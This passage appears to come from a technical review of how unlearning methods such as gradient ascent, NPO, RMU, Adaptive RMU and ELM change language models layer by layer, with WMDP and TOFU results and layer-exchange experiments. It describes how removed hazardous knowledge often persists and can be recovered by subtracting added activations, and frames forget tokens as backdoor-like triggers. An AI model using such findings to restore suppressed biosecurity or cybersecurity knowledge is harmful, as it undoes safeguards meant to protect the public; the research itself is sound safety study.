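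For each forget question, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt was compared before and after unlearning, using cosine similarity. The similarity stayed very high for about the first two thirds of the layers, dropping slightly more for Chinese than for the other languages, and then fell sharply.

Balaji and colleagues found a similar pattern using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another and equals 1 when the arrangements match. CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped in the final ones. The drop was steepest for harmful inputs of the type used in training.

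Late divergence doesn't establish that the late weights changed most, because the residual stream accumulates changes. Suppose unlearning makes each of a model's 28 layers add the same small vector, perpendicular to the original stream and 1% of its length. If the original stream keeps a constant length, a total deviation of $\varepsilon$ times that length gives a cosine similarity of

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

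| After layer | Total deviation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9% | 0.996 |
| 19 | 19% | 0.982 |
| 28 | 28% | 0.963 |

Although every layer contributes equally, the similarity falls by 0.004 over the first nine layers and by 0.019 over the last nine. Equal contributions alone don't explain the sharp bend that Xiang and colleagues describe. Late layers could, for example, amplify an existing difference or add larger differences of their own, but their curves don't show which explanation is right.

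Other measurements in the same study show that unlearning also changed the early layers. Xiang and colleagues scaled the hidden states to equal length and averaged them over all the forget questions. In most languages, unlearning moved this average by roughly the same distance at every layer. For an individual question, the distance between the states before and after unlearning was small in the early layers and grew sharply near the output. Unlearning thus seems to have produced a general shift from the early layers onward, followed by changes specific to each question in later layers. Chinese was again an exception, with a larger general shift at around layers 8 to 18.

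They also tested whether shifts of this kind suppress the answers. They unlearned a different group of authors, averaged the change in the hidden states at each layer, and subtracted that average from the states of the original unlearned model. Doing this at middle and late layers recovered more than half of the lost performance on the English forget questions, while random vectors of matching size recovered much less. Gradient ascent and NPO showed the same pattern. The recovery is close to a best case because they tuned the strength of the intervention on the forget questions themselves. The result links the forgetting to a shift already present in the middle layers.

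The size of an activation change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. After Balaji and colleagues unlearned harmful text requests in LLaVA, the model failed to refuse 1% of harmful requests presented as images, down from 86%. Yet its activations for harmful images changed little, with a CKA of 0.95.

### Stronger effects in early layers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their measure, the G-effect, is the dot product of two gradients:

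$$e = \nabla_\theta R(D)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta L_u(D_f)$$

$L_u$ is the unlearning loss, and $R(D)$ is the ordinary prediction loss on some data $D$. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L_u$, which changes $R$ by about $-\eta e$, where the G-effect $e$ is the dot product of the gradients of $L_u$ and $R$. A negative G-effect means that the prediction loss rises, which is intended on the forget set but is damage on other data. The dot product is a sum over weights, so each layer's share can be calculated separately.

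Wang and colleagues applied the G-effect to Llama-2-7B over about 60 steps of unlearning 5% of TOFU, dividing the layers into three groups: 1 to 11, 12 to 22 and 23 to 33. Under gradient ascent, the first group had a much larger G-effect than the other two. NPO's effects were smaller overall and also weakened with depth. They conclude that unlearning distorts general knowledge in the early layers, but the G-effect doesn't identify what kind of knowledge a layer holds.

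For gradient ascent on the forget set, the measure has a simple form. The loss $L_{\text{GA}}$ is then just $-R$, which gives

$$e = -\lVert \nabla_\theta R(D_f) \rVert^2$$

Each layer's share is minus the squared length of its gradient. The early layers dominate because their gradients are longer. One likely reason is that a change to an early layer affects the output both directly, through the residual stream, and through every later layer that takes the stream as input.

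The G-effect predicts what plain gradient descent would do, but by default Wang and colleagues train with AdamW, whose step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. They also scale down any gradient longer than 1, and under gradient ascent the G-effect on the forget set reached about −350,000, which corresponds to a gradient length of nearly 600. The G-effect therefore measures how sensitive the loss is to each layer's weights, not how far those weights moved.

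The unembedding was an exception to the weakening with depth. Its G-effect was large under gradient ascent and did not fade to zero, but it was negligible under NPO. The gradient derived above explains much of this difference. As $p_y$ approaches zero, the gradient on $u_y$ approaches $h$ and stays there under gradient ascent, whereas NPO's weighting term shrinks it. But that term also shrinks the other layers' gradients, so it doesn't explain why the unembedding's G-effect under NPO was so small compared with theirs.

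Wang and colleagues attribute the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent to a factor of $1/p_y$ in its gradient, which passed $10^{17}$ at around step 30. This can't be the whole explanation, because the factor multiplies the gradient of $p_y$, which itself contains $p_y$. The two cancel, so the prediction error never exceeds 1. The rest of the growth must come from elsewhere in the network, such as hidden states with larger norms or layers that respond more strongly to small changes.

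They also tried RMU with its loss at the 11th, 22nd and 33rd layers. Unlearning worked best with the loss at the 22nd layer and was notably unstable with it at the 33rd. RMU's loss has a different minimum from gradient ascent's, so RMU can be unstable near the output even if suppression there is easy. Gradient ascent only has to lower the answer's score, which a small change in one direction can achieve. RMU pushes the whole hidden state towards a random vector, and at the last layer almost nothing remains between that vector and the output.

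### How the results fit together

To a first approximation, a layer's contribution to forgetting is the sensitivity of the loss to its weights multiplied by how far those weights move in the relevant direction. Suppose an early layer has a sensitivity of 10 and moves by 0.1, while a late layer has a sensitivity of 2 and moves by 0.5. Both raise the loss on the forget set by 1, because the early layer's larger gradient makes up for its smaller update. Hidden states may still diverge most near the end of the model, where the residual stream has accumulated both changes.

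The three sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. The LoRA norms measure how far the weights moved, the G-effect measures sensitivity, and the similarity curves measure the change accumulated in the residual stream. None of them measures how much a layer contributes to the forgetting. Exchanging parts of the original and unlearned models comes closer to testing that. Lee, Kim and Jo did this with hidden states to score the depth of unlearning by NPO and SimNPO.

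Differences in training also matter. Wang and colleagues analysed gradient ascent and NPO without a refusal target, while Balaji and colleagues combined gradient ascent with refusals and updated only attention adapters. Xiang and colleagues used full fine-tuning but compared hidden states, not the sizes of weight changes. A layer-by-layer comparison of weights after full fine-tuning with gradient ascent or NPO alone would make a much stronger case that these losses mainly change late weights. The existing results best support the narrower claim that unlearning with refusals makes hidden states diverge most in the late layers.

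### Whether the change in the unembedding matters

Hong and colleagues reported a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the unembedding before and after unlearning. That sounds like no change at all, but the formula for the residual stream applies to matrices too. Solving it for the relative change gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{0.999^2} - 1} \approx 0.045$$

A matrix can thus change by 4.5% of its length and still have a similarity of 0.999 to the original. In the earlier illustration of Adam, 60 steady steps moved every weight by 3% of its typical size. A change of that size perpendicular to the original matrix would leave a similarity of about 0.9996.

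A change of 4.5% can be enough to suppress an answer. Suppose the lengths of $u_y$ and $h$ multiply to 100 and the cosine between them is 0.2, so the answer's score is 20. Moving $u_y$ by 4.5% of its length in the direction opposite to $h$ lowers the score by 4.5. If another token's score stays the same, the answer's odds against that token fall by a factor of $e^{4.5}$, or about 90.

The change might also be concentrated in a few rows. LLaMA2's unembedding has 32,000 rows, one per token. If they all had the same length, setting 63 of them to zero would erase the model's learned scores for 63 tokens but still leave a cosine similarity of 0.99902 over the whole matrix. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so doubling every weight would leave it at 1. This matters especially for gradient ascent because Wang and colleagues suspect that the unembedding lowers the loss partly by rescaling.

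The restoration experiments of Hong and colleagues provide better evidence. Most of the original output returned with the unlearned model's unembedding still in place, so changes to that matrix can't have caused most of the forgetting in those models. But Hong and colleagues did not test gradient ascent alone, which has no retain loss to restrain it and whose effect on the unembedding did not fade. Restoring the original unembedding in a model unlearned with gradient ascent alone would show how much of the suppression the matrix causes.

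## RMU: training a few layers and disturbing all the later ones

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains only weights chosen in advance. In Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, it trains one matrix in each of three early layers and freezes every other weight. These changes disturb the hidden states of all the later layers, so it is hard to tell whether the hazardous facts were stored in the weights that RMU changed.

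### The algorithm

Li and colleagues published RMU together with the WMDP benchmark. The biology forget set consists of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, so its effect has to carry over from the documents to questions about them.

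Training has four steps:

1. Draw a vector $u$ with as many entries as the hidden state, each a random number between 0 and 1, and rescale it to length 1. The vector then stays the same throughout training.
2. Run the model on forget text and measure the squared distance between its hidden states at the target layer $\ell$ and the vector $cu$. The designer sets the scale $c$.
3. Run the model and a frozen copy of the original on retain text, and measure the squared distance between their hidden states at the same layer.
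4. Adjust the trainable weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two distances, and repeat for a few hundred batches.

With $h_t$ for the hidden state of token $t$ at the target layer and $\bar h_t$ for the same state in the original model, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_t \lVert h_t - cu \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\sum_t \lVert h_t - \bar h_t \rVert^2\right]$$

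The forget term has the same target for every token of every forget document and includes no questions or answers, so training can minimize it without targeting any particular fact.

Li and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model. A score of 25% on WMDP or MMLU is what guessing would give.

| Model | Target layer | $c$ | $\alpha$ | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
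|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

Overall accuracy on MMLU fell only slightly, but it fell further in some subjects close to the unlearned ones. In Zephyr-7B, it fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology and from 65% to 45% on computer security, but by only about five points on college biology. Accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions, which Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn, stayed at 45.8%.

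In the first version of the method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), Li and colleagues compared the model's hidden states for prompts that called it a novice at some hazardous topic with those for prompts that called it an expert. They then pushed the hidden states for forget text in the direction from expert to novice. In further experiments, they found that CUT worked because it made the hidden-state vectors longer, and that the direction hardly mattered. They got equally good results when they replaced the novice direction with a random vector of the same length.

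The random vector's direction is only partly random, because all its entries are positive. Two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, whereas vectors with entries of either sign would have a similarity near zero.

### One target layer, three trained layers

Li and colleagues compute RMU's loss at a single layer $\ell$ but update the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, so a target layer of 7 means training layers 5, 6 and 7. They found that updating these three layers was sufficient in practice, and it saves memory. They freeze the lower layers, which would otherwise also receive a gradient. Descriptions of RMU often omit this distinction between the loss and the weights and present the method as a change to a single layer.

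Within the three layers, Li and colleagues restrict training to the MLPs because they hold that these encode knowledge. Their code trains only the MLPs' down projections. Later users have kept this pattern. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shirasko's *gemma-2-2b-it-rmu-golf* lists the settings for a small Gemma 2 model that unlearned the topic of golf: target layer 8, trained layers 6, 7 and 8, and parameter index 6. Models of this type usually order a layer's matrices as query, key, value, attention output, gate, up and down, so index 6, counting from 0, is the down projection.

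In Zephyr-7B, each down projection has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 59 million. Three of them make up roughly 2.4% of the model's weights.

The RMU loss does not determine the target layer, the trained layers, the choice of matrices or the scale, and Hager and colleagues tuned each of these independently. Two papers can therefore both report using RMU at layer 7 but have changed different weights.

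Training only the down projections limits how the model can produce the vector $cu$. In the lowest trained layer, whose inputs are unchanged, only the value vectors can move. Let $k$ be the full set of coefficients for one token, and suppose that training adds the matrix $uq^{\top}$ to the down projection $W$, where $q$ is a vector of learned weights. The MLP's output becomes

$$(W + uq^{\top})k = Wk + (q \cdot k)\,u$$

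$q \cdot k$ determines how much of $u$ the layer adds. If it is about $c/3$ for forget text and about zero for retain text, three such layers add roughly $cu$ to the residual stream on forget text and almost nothing on retain text. The matrix has the same form as a ROME edit, but ROME computes its key for one subject, whereas $q$ has to respond to text from a whole field.

On this account, $q$ is a topic detector built from neurons that already responded to the topic. Some of those neurons may also have supplied facts, and adding $u$ to their value vectors would then interfere with those facts. Others may respond to little more than virology vocabulary. The loss rewards using either kind equally. Nobody has yet confirmed in detail that trained RMU models work this way, although the outputs of the trained layers behave as the account predicts.

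### Why a fixed scale fails in later layers

Li and colleagues tried every target layer from the third to the last and chose fairly early ones, but did not explain why these worked best. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, repeated the search on Zephyr-7B with $c$ fixed at 6.5. RMU worked with target layers 3 to 10 and failed with layers 11 to 31, the last in their numbering.

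They traced the failure to the length of the hidden states, which grows through the network as each layer adds its output. In the early layers, the states for forget text started out shorter than 6.5 and lengthened towards that value during training. In the middle and late layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length did not change during training, and the forget loss did not converge.

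As an example with invented lengths, suppose the hidden state is perpendicular to $u$ and the trained layers simply add $cu$ to it.

| Original length | Squared distance to target, before | After adding $cu$ | Reduction | Cosine between new state and $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.25 | 9 | 82% | 0.91 |
| 30 | 942.25 | 900 | 4.5% | 0.21 |

When the original state has length 3, adding the same vector for every token removes most of the loss and turns the state almost entirely towards $u$, but at length 30 it does very little. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the original state, which differs from token to token. The trained layers could reduce that loss only by cancelling what all the earlier layers had added, which is much harder to learn than adding a constant vector.

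The remedy of Dang and colleagues, Adaptive RMU, ties the scale to the length of the original hidden state:

$$c \;\rightarrow\; \beta\,\lVert \bar h \rVert$$

They set $\beta$ to 5, which makes the target five times as long as the state it replaces at any layer. In the example, adding the target vector would remove 25/26 of the loss, or about 96%, for both lengths. The designer still has to tune $\beta$, but no longer has to search for a new $c$ at every layer.

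With target layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU reduced accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, compared with 28.8% on both for ordinary RMU. Its MMLU accuracy was slightly worse, at 55.0% against 56.8%. The advantage was larger with later target layers, where Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy by a further 15.6% on biology and 9.6% on cybersecurity, averaged over layers 11 to 31.

Dang and colleagues also applied Adaptive RMU at every layer from 3 to 31 of three other models. Each cell below gives accuracy on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and MMLU, in that order.

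| Target layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 / 41.1 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 43.9 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 44.1 / 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0 / 40.7 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 32.5 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 42.1 / 54.5 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 37.7 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 24.5 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 24.8 / 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 25.5 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 26.8 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 10 | 27.1 / 23.9 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 32.5 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 26.7 / 47.4 |
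| 13 | 26.0 / 24.3 / 57.0 | 65.2 / 35.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 25.8 / 55.9 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 28.0 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 27.5 / 56.7 |
| 21 | 41.0 / 26.7 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 28.6 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 26.6 / 58.1 |
| 25 | 39.2 / 34.3 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 45.5 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 43.9 / 58.6 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 40.6 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 43.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 43.4 / 58.2 |

Early target layers still tend to work best, but the pattern is irregular. In Llama-3-8B, biology accuracy stays near its original level with target layers 10 to 13 and drops again at 15 to 19. In Yi-6B, unlearning succeeds at layer 7 (26.1%) and layer 9 (26.2%) but fails at layer 8 (63.3%). Those three runs trained layers 5–7, 7–9 and 6–8, so the failed run shares two of its three layers with each successful one. Where the facts are stored can't easily explain this result. An unlucky random vector or an unstable training run is a more likely cause.

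The failures at the very end of the network probably also have to do with training. With target layer 31, MMLU barely changed either, which suggests that the activations never got close to the large target vector. Dang and colleagues trained for 500 steps with AdamW at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so a weight with a steady gradient could move by about 0.025 in total. This limit is the same at every layer, but the target vector gets longer with depth. A longer run or a higher learning rate at the late layers would test this explanation.

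Late layers may also respond less to a disturbance. Dang and colleagues added a fixed amount of noise to the hidden state at one layer and measured the relative change in the output of later layers. The effect shrank with depth in all three original models they tested. A disturbance at layer 7 passes through many more layers that can turn it into errors than one at layer 28 does. However, Wang and colleagues found that RMU was unstable on TOFU when its loss was at the last layer, so the effects of a late target can vary a lot with the scale and the data.

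### Toxicity and updates at several depths

RMU's single target layer works better for removing hazardous knowledge than for removing some other things, such as toxicity. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to make four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, write less toxic text. When they applied the RMU-style objective they had used for hazardous knowledge, toxicity fell by only 2–3%.

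They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, at each of several layers to tell toxic from harmless text. Each probe yields a direction $p_i$ in the hidden states of its layer. Most pairs of directions from different layers of Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so no one direction stands for toxicity throughout the network. Their forget loss therefore covers a set of layers $I$ and penalizes the toxic component in each:

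$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{\text{toxic}}\left[\sum_{i \in I} \left(h^{(i)} \cdot p_i\right)^2\right]$$

The loss is zero when the hidden state of the last token has no component along any of the directions. Unlike RMU's loss, it doesn't constrain the rest of the state. Atil and colleagues varied the number and position of the updated layers. In their main experiments, they updated three early, three middle and three late layers. Toxicity fell by 6–24%, depending on the model.

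They argue that hazardous knowledge and toxicity need different objectives because models represent them differently. Their comparison with RMU only partly supports this, because it changes the number of layers, the directions and the form of the loss all at once, and because RMU did not always remove hazardous knowledge in their experiments either. They scored each model by multiplying forgetting by retained MMLU performance, so higher is better. For hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, RMU scored 0.29, the same as the original model. If RMU had no effect there on the task it was designed for, its failure on toxicity is weak evidence that toxicity needs a different objective. Mistral-7B is a better test, because RMU raised its score for hazardous knowledge from 0.28 to 0.40, while its score for toxicity fell from 0.32 to 0.31.

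### A forget prompt above the target layer

Suppose a user asks the unlearned Zephyr-7B a question about engineering a virus. Up to layer 4, the computation is identical to the original model's. In layers 5 to 7, the altered down projections respond to the topic and add a large multiple of $u$ at many token positions. The weights from layer 8 on are unchanged. The hidden states of the two models are very similar up to the target layer and then diverge abruptly.

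Two features of the architecture stop the later layers from recovering. First, each attention or MLP block rescales its input to a standard length. If the original state has length 3 and the added vector length 6.5, the original content makes up only about 42% of the combined length after rescaling. With Adaptive RMU and $\beta = 5$, it would make up about 20%. The later blocks thus receive a weakened version of the information they need, mixed with a strong, meaningless signal. Second, the rescaling keeps the blocks' outputs to a fairly ordinary size, so they can't easily outweigh a very long vector already in the residual stream.

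If the states at all the earlier positions point mostly along $u$, their attention keys also become hard to tell apart. A later layer might then fail to extract an attribute from the subject's vector even if some trace of the attribute remains.

Measurements agree with this account. Li and colleagues found that Yi-34B's hidden states grew far longer on forget text after about 200 training steps, while their lengths stayed close to the original model's on ordinary biology and computing text not used in training. In Zephyr-7B, Dang and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between $u$ and the states for forget text rose with the scale $c$, until most values were near 1. Larger scales also lowered accuracy faster on both MMLU and WMDP.

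Dang and colleagues worked out what this does to the output. Let $g$ stand for all the layers above the target and $U$ for the unembedding, both unchanged. If unlearning succeeds completely, the state of every forget token at the target layer is $cu + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. To a first approximation, the token scores are

$$U g(cu + \epsilon) \approx U g(cu) + U J \epsilon$$

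with $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $cu$. The first term is the same for every hazardous question and the second is noise, so the scores carry no information about what the user asked. The model should then be unsure of every token. To check, Dang and colleagues had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest score at every step. After RMU, these scores were generally lower and varied less. Real prompts don't lose all their information, but the approximation explains why RMU models often answer hazardous questions with gibberish, when a model that was merely ignorant would give a fluent wrong answer.

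Measuring activations can easily give the wrong location for the weights that RMU changes. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its own method with RMU and with circuit breakers, a related technique that redirects hidden states for harmful content. All three changed activations mostly in the later layers, and RMU's changes were scattered across both tokens and layers. RMU with an early target layer would produce that pattern without changing the later weights.

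The role of length is less clear than the history of CUT suggests. Atil and colleagues replaced RMU's squared distances with cosine similarities, which ignore length, and let the training process adjust $\alpha$. When unlearning hazardous knowledge, this version scored higher than RMU in three of their four models. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored zero, which means that MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Each block rescales its input, so the later layers presumably respond to the direction of the combined state, and adding a very long vector is one reliable way to change that direction.

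### Forget tokens as triggers

If the trained layers work as a topic detector, harmless text that shares vocabulary with the forget texts should trigger it. Experiments with different retain sets give some evidence for this. When Dang and colleagues replaced Wikitext with the biology and computing texts that accompany WMDP, Adaptive RMU stopped working in Zephyr-7B at almost every target layer. At the two layers where accuracy on both WMDP subjects fell close to chance, MMLU also fell to about 30%. They point to the overlap in vocabulary between the forget and retain texts. The average overlap score for single words was 20.8% in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity. With more overlap, a detector has fewer features that distinguish the two sets of texts.

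Narrower forget topics caused similar trouble. With target layer 7, the same method reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's economics questions from 58.0% to 27.0%, but accuracy on the subjects the model was supposed to retain also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%. Unlearning law and physics caused the same kind of damage.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, describe the problem as a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In this analogy, the forget set is the doctored data, its tokens are the triggers, and the random vector is the response the attacker wants. The backdoor is unintended here, but a single forget token in an otherwise harmless question can make the model misbehave.

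Dang and colleagues treat the stray token as small random noise $\epsilon$ in the hidden state of the harmless question. The change in the output is then approximately $J\epsilon$, so it depends on how strongly the trained layers react and how sensitive the later layers are. They propose adding small random noise to the hidden states of retain text during training, which teaches the model to behave normally under such disturbances. They report that this makes unlearned models considerably more robust and preserves their scores on forget and retain data.

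They also use noise to connect RMU with methods such as NPO. If $v$ is a small random vector with variance $\mu$ in each direction, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the prediction loss $L$ with respect to the hidden state $z$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(z + v)\right] \approx L(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Where the loss curves upwards, the second term is positive, so random noise raises the loss on forget text much as gradient ascent does. However, the formula holds only for small disturbances, and RMU's vector is often longer than the hidden state. The formula also averages over many random vectors, whereas RMU uses the same one throughout. The two kinds of method have a similar effect on the output, but they don't necessarily change the same weights.

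The backdoor account fits the detector account well, and Dang and colleagues conclude from the backdoor account that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Misbehaviour on harmless questions is only indirect evidence for this conclusion, because a model could have both a backdoor trigger and damaged knowledge.

### Replacing the random vector

Since the loss works with nearly any target, later methods have chosen targets that make the model behave more usefully. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a variant called ReVa replaces the random vector with a refusal vector so that the model is more honest about what it won't or can't answer. LUNAR has much the same aim.

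*Beyond Forgetting* links the approach to the idea that models represent many concepts as directions in their hidden states. If that is right, pushing the hidden states of forget text along a meaningful direction can bring out behaviours besides forgetting.

In one sense, this returns to CUT, whose novice direction was also intended to represent something. Li and colleagues dropped that direction because it didn't lower WMDP scores any further, but they were not trying to control how the model responds. The choice of vector can greatly change what the user reads while hardly affecting the test score. In either case, the vector doesn't depend on the facts themselves.

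### Whether the trained layers hold the knowledge

RMU changes only three matrices in Zephyr-7B, so all of the forgetting is due to them, and restoring them recovers the original model exactly. The same would be true if the target were layer 17 instead of layer 7, although RMU would then change three different matrices. In Mistral-7B, the adaptive version also removes most of the biology score with the target at layer 17. Changing either set of matrices can cause forgetting, but this doesn't show that either set stores the facts, because a layer can block information that it never stored.

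Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of models that had undergone CUT, to test whether the right answers to WMDP questions could still be read off at any layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance, but this result also leaves the question open. The earliest layers may not have computed an answer yet, even in the original model, and the later ones compute theirs from disturbed inputs. We would therefore expect the same result if the facts were still in the weights but the model could no longer use them.

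Removing the component that RMU adds to the residual stream gives more direct evidence. The unlearned Zephyr-7B then writes coherent text again, and its hidden states come much closer to the original ones. It regains about 71% of the accuracy it lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% of what it lost on cybersecurity. On the scores that Li and colleagues report, that would mean roughly 54% and 35% correct, compared with 63.7% and 44.0% before unlearning. Most of the biology loss therefore comes from a disturbance that masks knowledge the model still has, while slightly more than half of the cybersecurity loss remains after the component is removed.

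The remaining loss could mean that RMU has destroyed some knowledge. Neurons that respond to hazardous text now have altered value vectors, and if they used to supply facts, those contributions may be gone even when the added component is absent. In Llama-3-8B, the adaptive version works best with target layers 5 to 7, which means training in layers 3 to 7. AlphaEdit changes facts in the same model by editing the same kind of matrix in layers 4 to 8, so some of the unwanted facts plausibly depend on weights that RMU changes. But some of the disturbance may also remain along other directions, which would keep the model from using facts that are still intact.

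Fine-tuning can't easily show which explanation is right. Li and colleagues used CUT for unlearning on Mistral-7B, then trained the model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. The forget set contains much of the relevant knowledge, so the model may have regained access to old facts or learned them again.

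## Exchanging layers between the original and the unlearned model

To exchange layers, the experimenter runs the original and the unlearned model on the same prompt, copies hidden states from one into the other at a chosen layer, and checks whether the answer returns or disappears. Because this involves no training, it can't reteach the unlearned model the forgotten facts, as fine-tuning can.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced patching between two models to explain why two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B tracked entities in a text better than Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from a fine-tuned version into Llama-7B was enough to make it perform as well. For unlearning, the simplest version of this patching copies the whole residual stream.

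### Joining two models at one layer

Let $T_l$ be layer $l$ of the original model, $T'_l$ the same layer of the unlearned model, and $H^{(k)}$ the hidden states at layer $k$ for all token positions. Layer $k+1$ takes only $H^{(k)}$ as input. If the experimenter puts the original model's $H^{(k)}$ into the unlearned model, nothing that the unlearned model computed in its first $k$ layers can affect the output. The whole computation, read from right to left, is

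$$T'_L \circ \dots \circ T'_{k+1} \circ T_k \circ \dots \circ T_1$$

Exchanging layers combines the original model's first $k$ layers and the unlearned model's remaining layers into a single network. When this network generates text, the experimenter has to repeat the exchange for every new token.

The equality holds only if the replacement covers every position. If the experimenter replaces only the final token's state, attention in layer $k+1$ still reads the unlearned model's states at the other positions, so the output depends on the early layers of both models.

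### What each direction tests

Suppose a model has four layers. Layer 1 identifies the Eiffel Tower, layer 2 adds its city to the residual stream, layer 3 carries the city to the final token, and layer 4 raises the score for "Paris". Four unlearning methods each stop the model from giving the answer:

- Method A stops layer 2 from adding the city.
- Method B stops layer 4 from raising the score.
- Method C makes layers 2 and 3 each add noise, and layer 4 fails only if it receives noise from both.
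- Method D also makes layers 2 and 3 add noise, but noise from either one makes layer 4 fail.

The table gives the answer after an exchange at layer 1, 2 or 3, in that order.

| Method | Original states in the unlearned model | Unlearned states in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong, right, right | right, wrong, wrong |
| B | wrong, wrong, wrong | right, right, right |
| C | wrong, right, right | right, right, wrong |
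| D | wrong, wrong, right | right, wrong, wrong |

Putting states from the original model into the unlearned model tests whether its later layers can still use them. After method A, they can as soon as the state contains the city, but after method B they can't, because layer 4 no longer responds to the city.

Putting states from the unlearned model into the original model tests whether those states still contain the fact in a usable form. After method B, the states up to and including layer 3 do. After methods C and D, the state at layer 3 also contains the city, but noise prevents the original layer 4 from using it. A wrong answer in this test can therefore mean either that the fact is missing from the state or that something masks it.

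Method C also shows why exchanging states in one direction is not enough to locate the change. Putting the original model's layer 2 states into the unlearned model restores the answer, even though the altered layer 3 still runs. The opposite exchange is needed to show that layer 3 contributes, because the original model fails only when it receives the noise from both altered layers.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same asymmetry in patching between two prompts. Restoring an answer shows that the patched states are sufficient for it, while breaking an answer shows that they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that other components can take over when one fails, and cite a case in which the others compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The original model's later layers might similarly hide some of the damage in unlearned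 states.

### Three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) exchanged layers between Zephyr-7B and three public versions of it that had unlearned WMDP material. One used RMU, another SimNPO, and the third ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*.

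ELM uses the original model's own predictions to define what forgetting should look like. For each forget passage, the model predicts the next token without a prefix, after a prefix $c_-$ that presents the writer as an expert on the topic, and after a prefix $c_+$ that presents the writer as a novice. The target probabilities are

$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid c_+)}{P(x \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

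If a token has a probability of 0.4 after the expert prefix and 0.1 after the novice prefix, $\eta = 1$ cuts its weight to a quarter. Gandikota and colleagues set $\eta$ to 500, so even a slight difference between the two probabilities is decisive. Training moves the unlearned model's predictions towards the target on forget text and keeps them unchanged on other text. For smaller models, another loss term trains the model to write fluently when a prompt raises the forgotten topic.

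ELM computes its loss on the model's output, as NPO does, but trains only rank-4 LoRA adapters in four early layers. Gandikota and colleagues compared several ranges of layers and found that early ones worked best. In Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7% and MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 56.6%. Without the low-rank limit, MMLU accuracy fell to 45.2%.

Sharma and Trivedi count layers from 1, so the layers that RMU trains in Zephyr-7B, numbered 5 to 7 so far, are layers 6 to 8 here. ELM trains layers 5 to 8. Sharma and Trivedi first tried the exchanges on 100 WMDP biology questions, then measured the most informative ones on all 1,273. The original model scores 65.0% on the full set.

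| Accuracy on WMDP biology (%) | RMU | ELM | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 30.3 | 24.2 | 46.0 |
| Unlearned model with original states | 63.2 at layer 6, 65.8 at layer 7 | 62.5 at layer 7 | 65.4 at layer 14 |
| Unlearned model with some original layers put back | 63 (layer 6), 62 (layer 7), 47 (layer 8) | 60 (layers 6–7), 64 (layers 7–8) | 55 (best single layer), 62 (best four in a row) |
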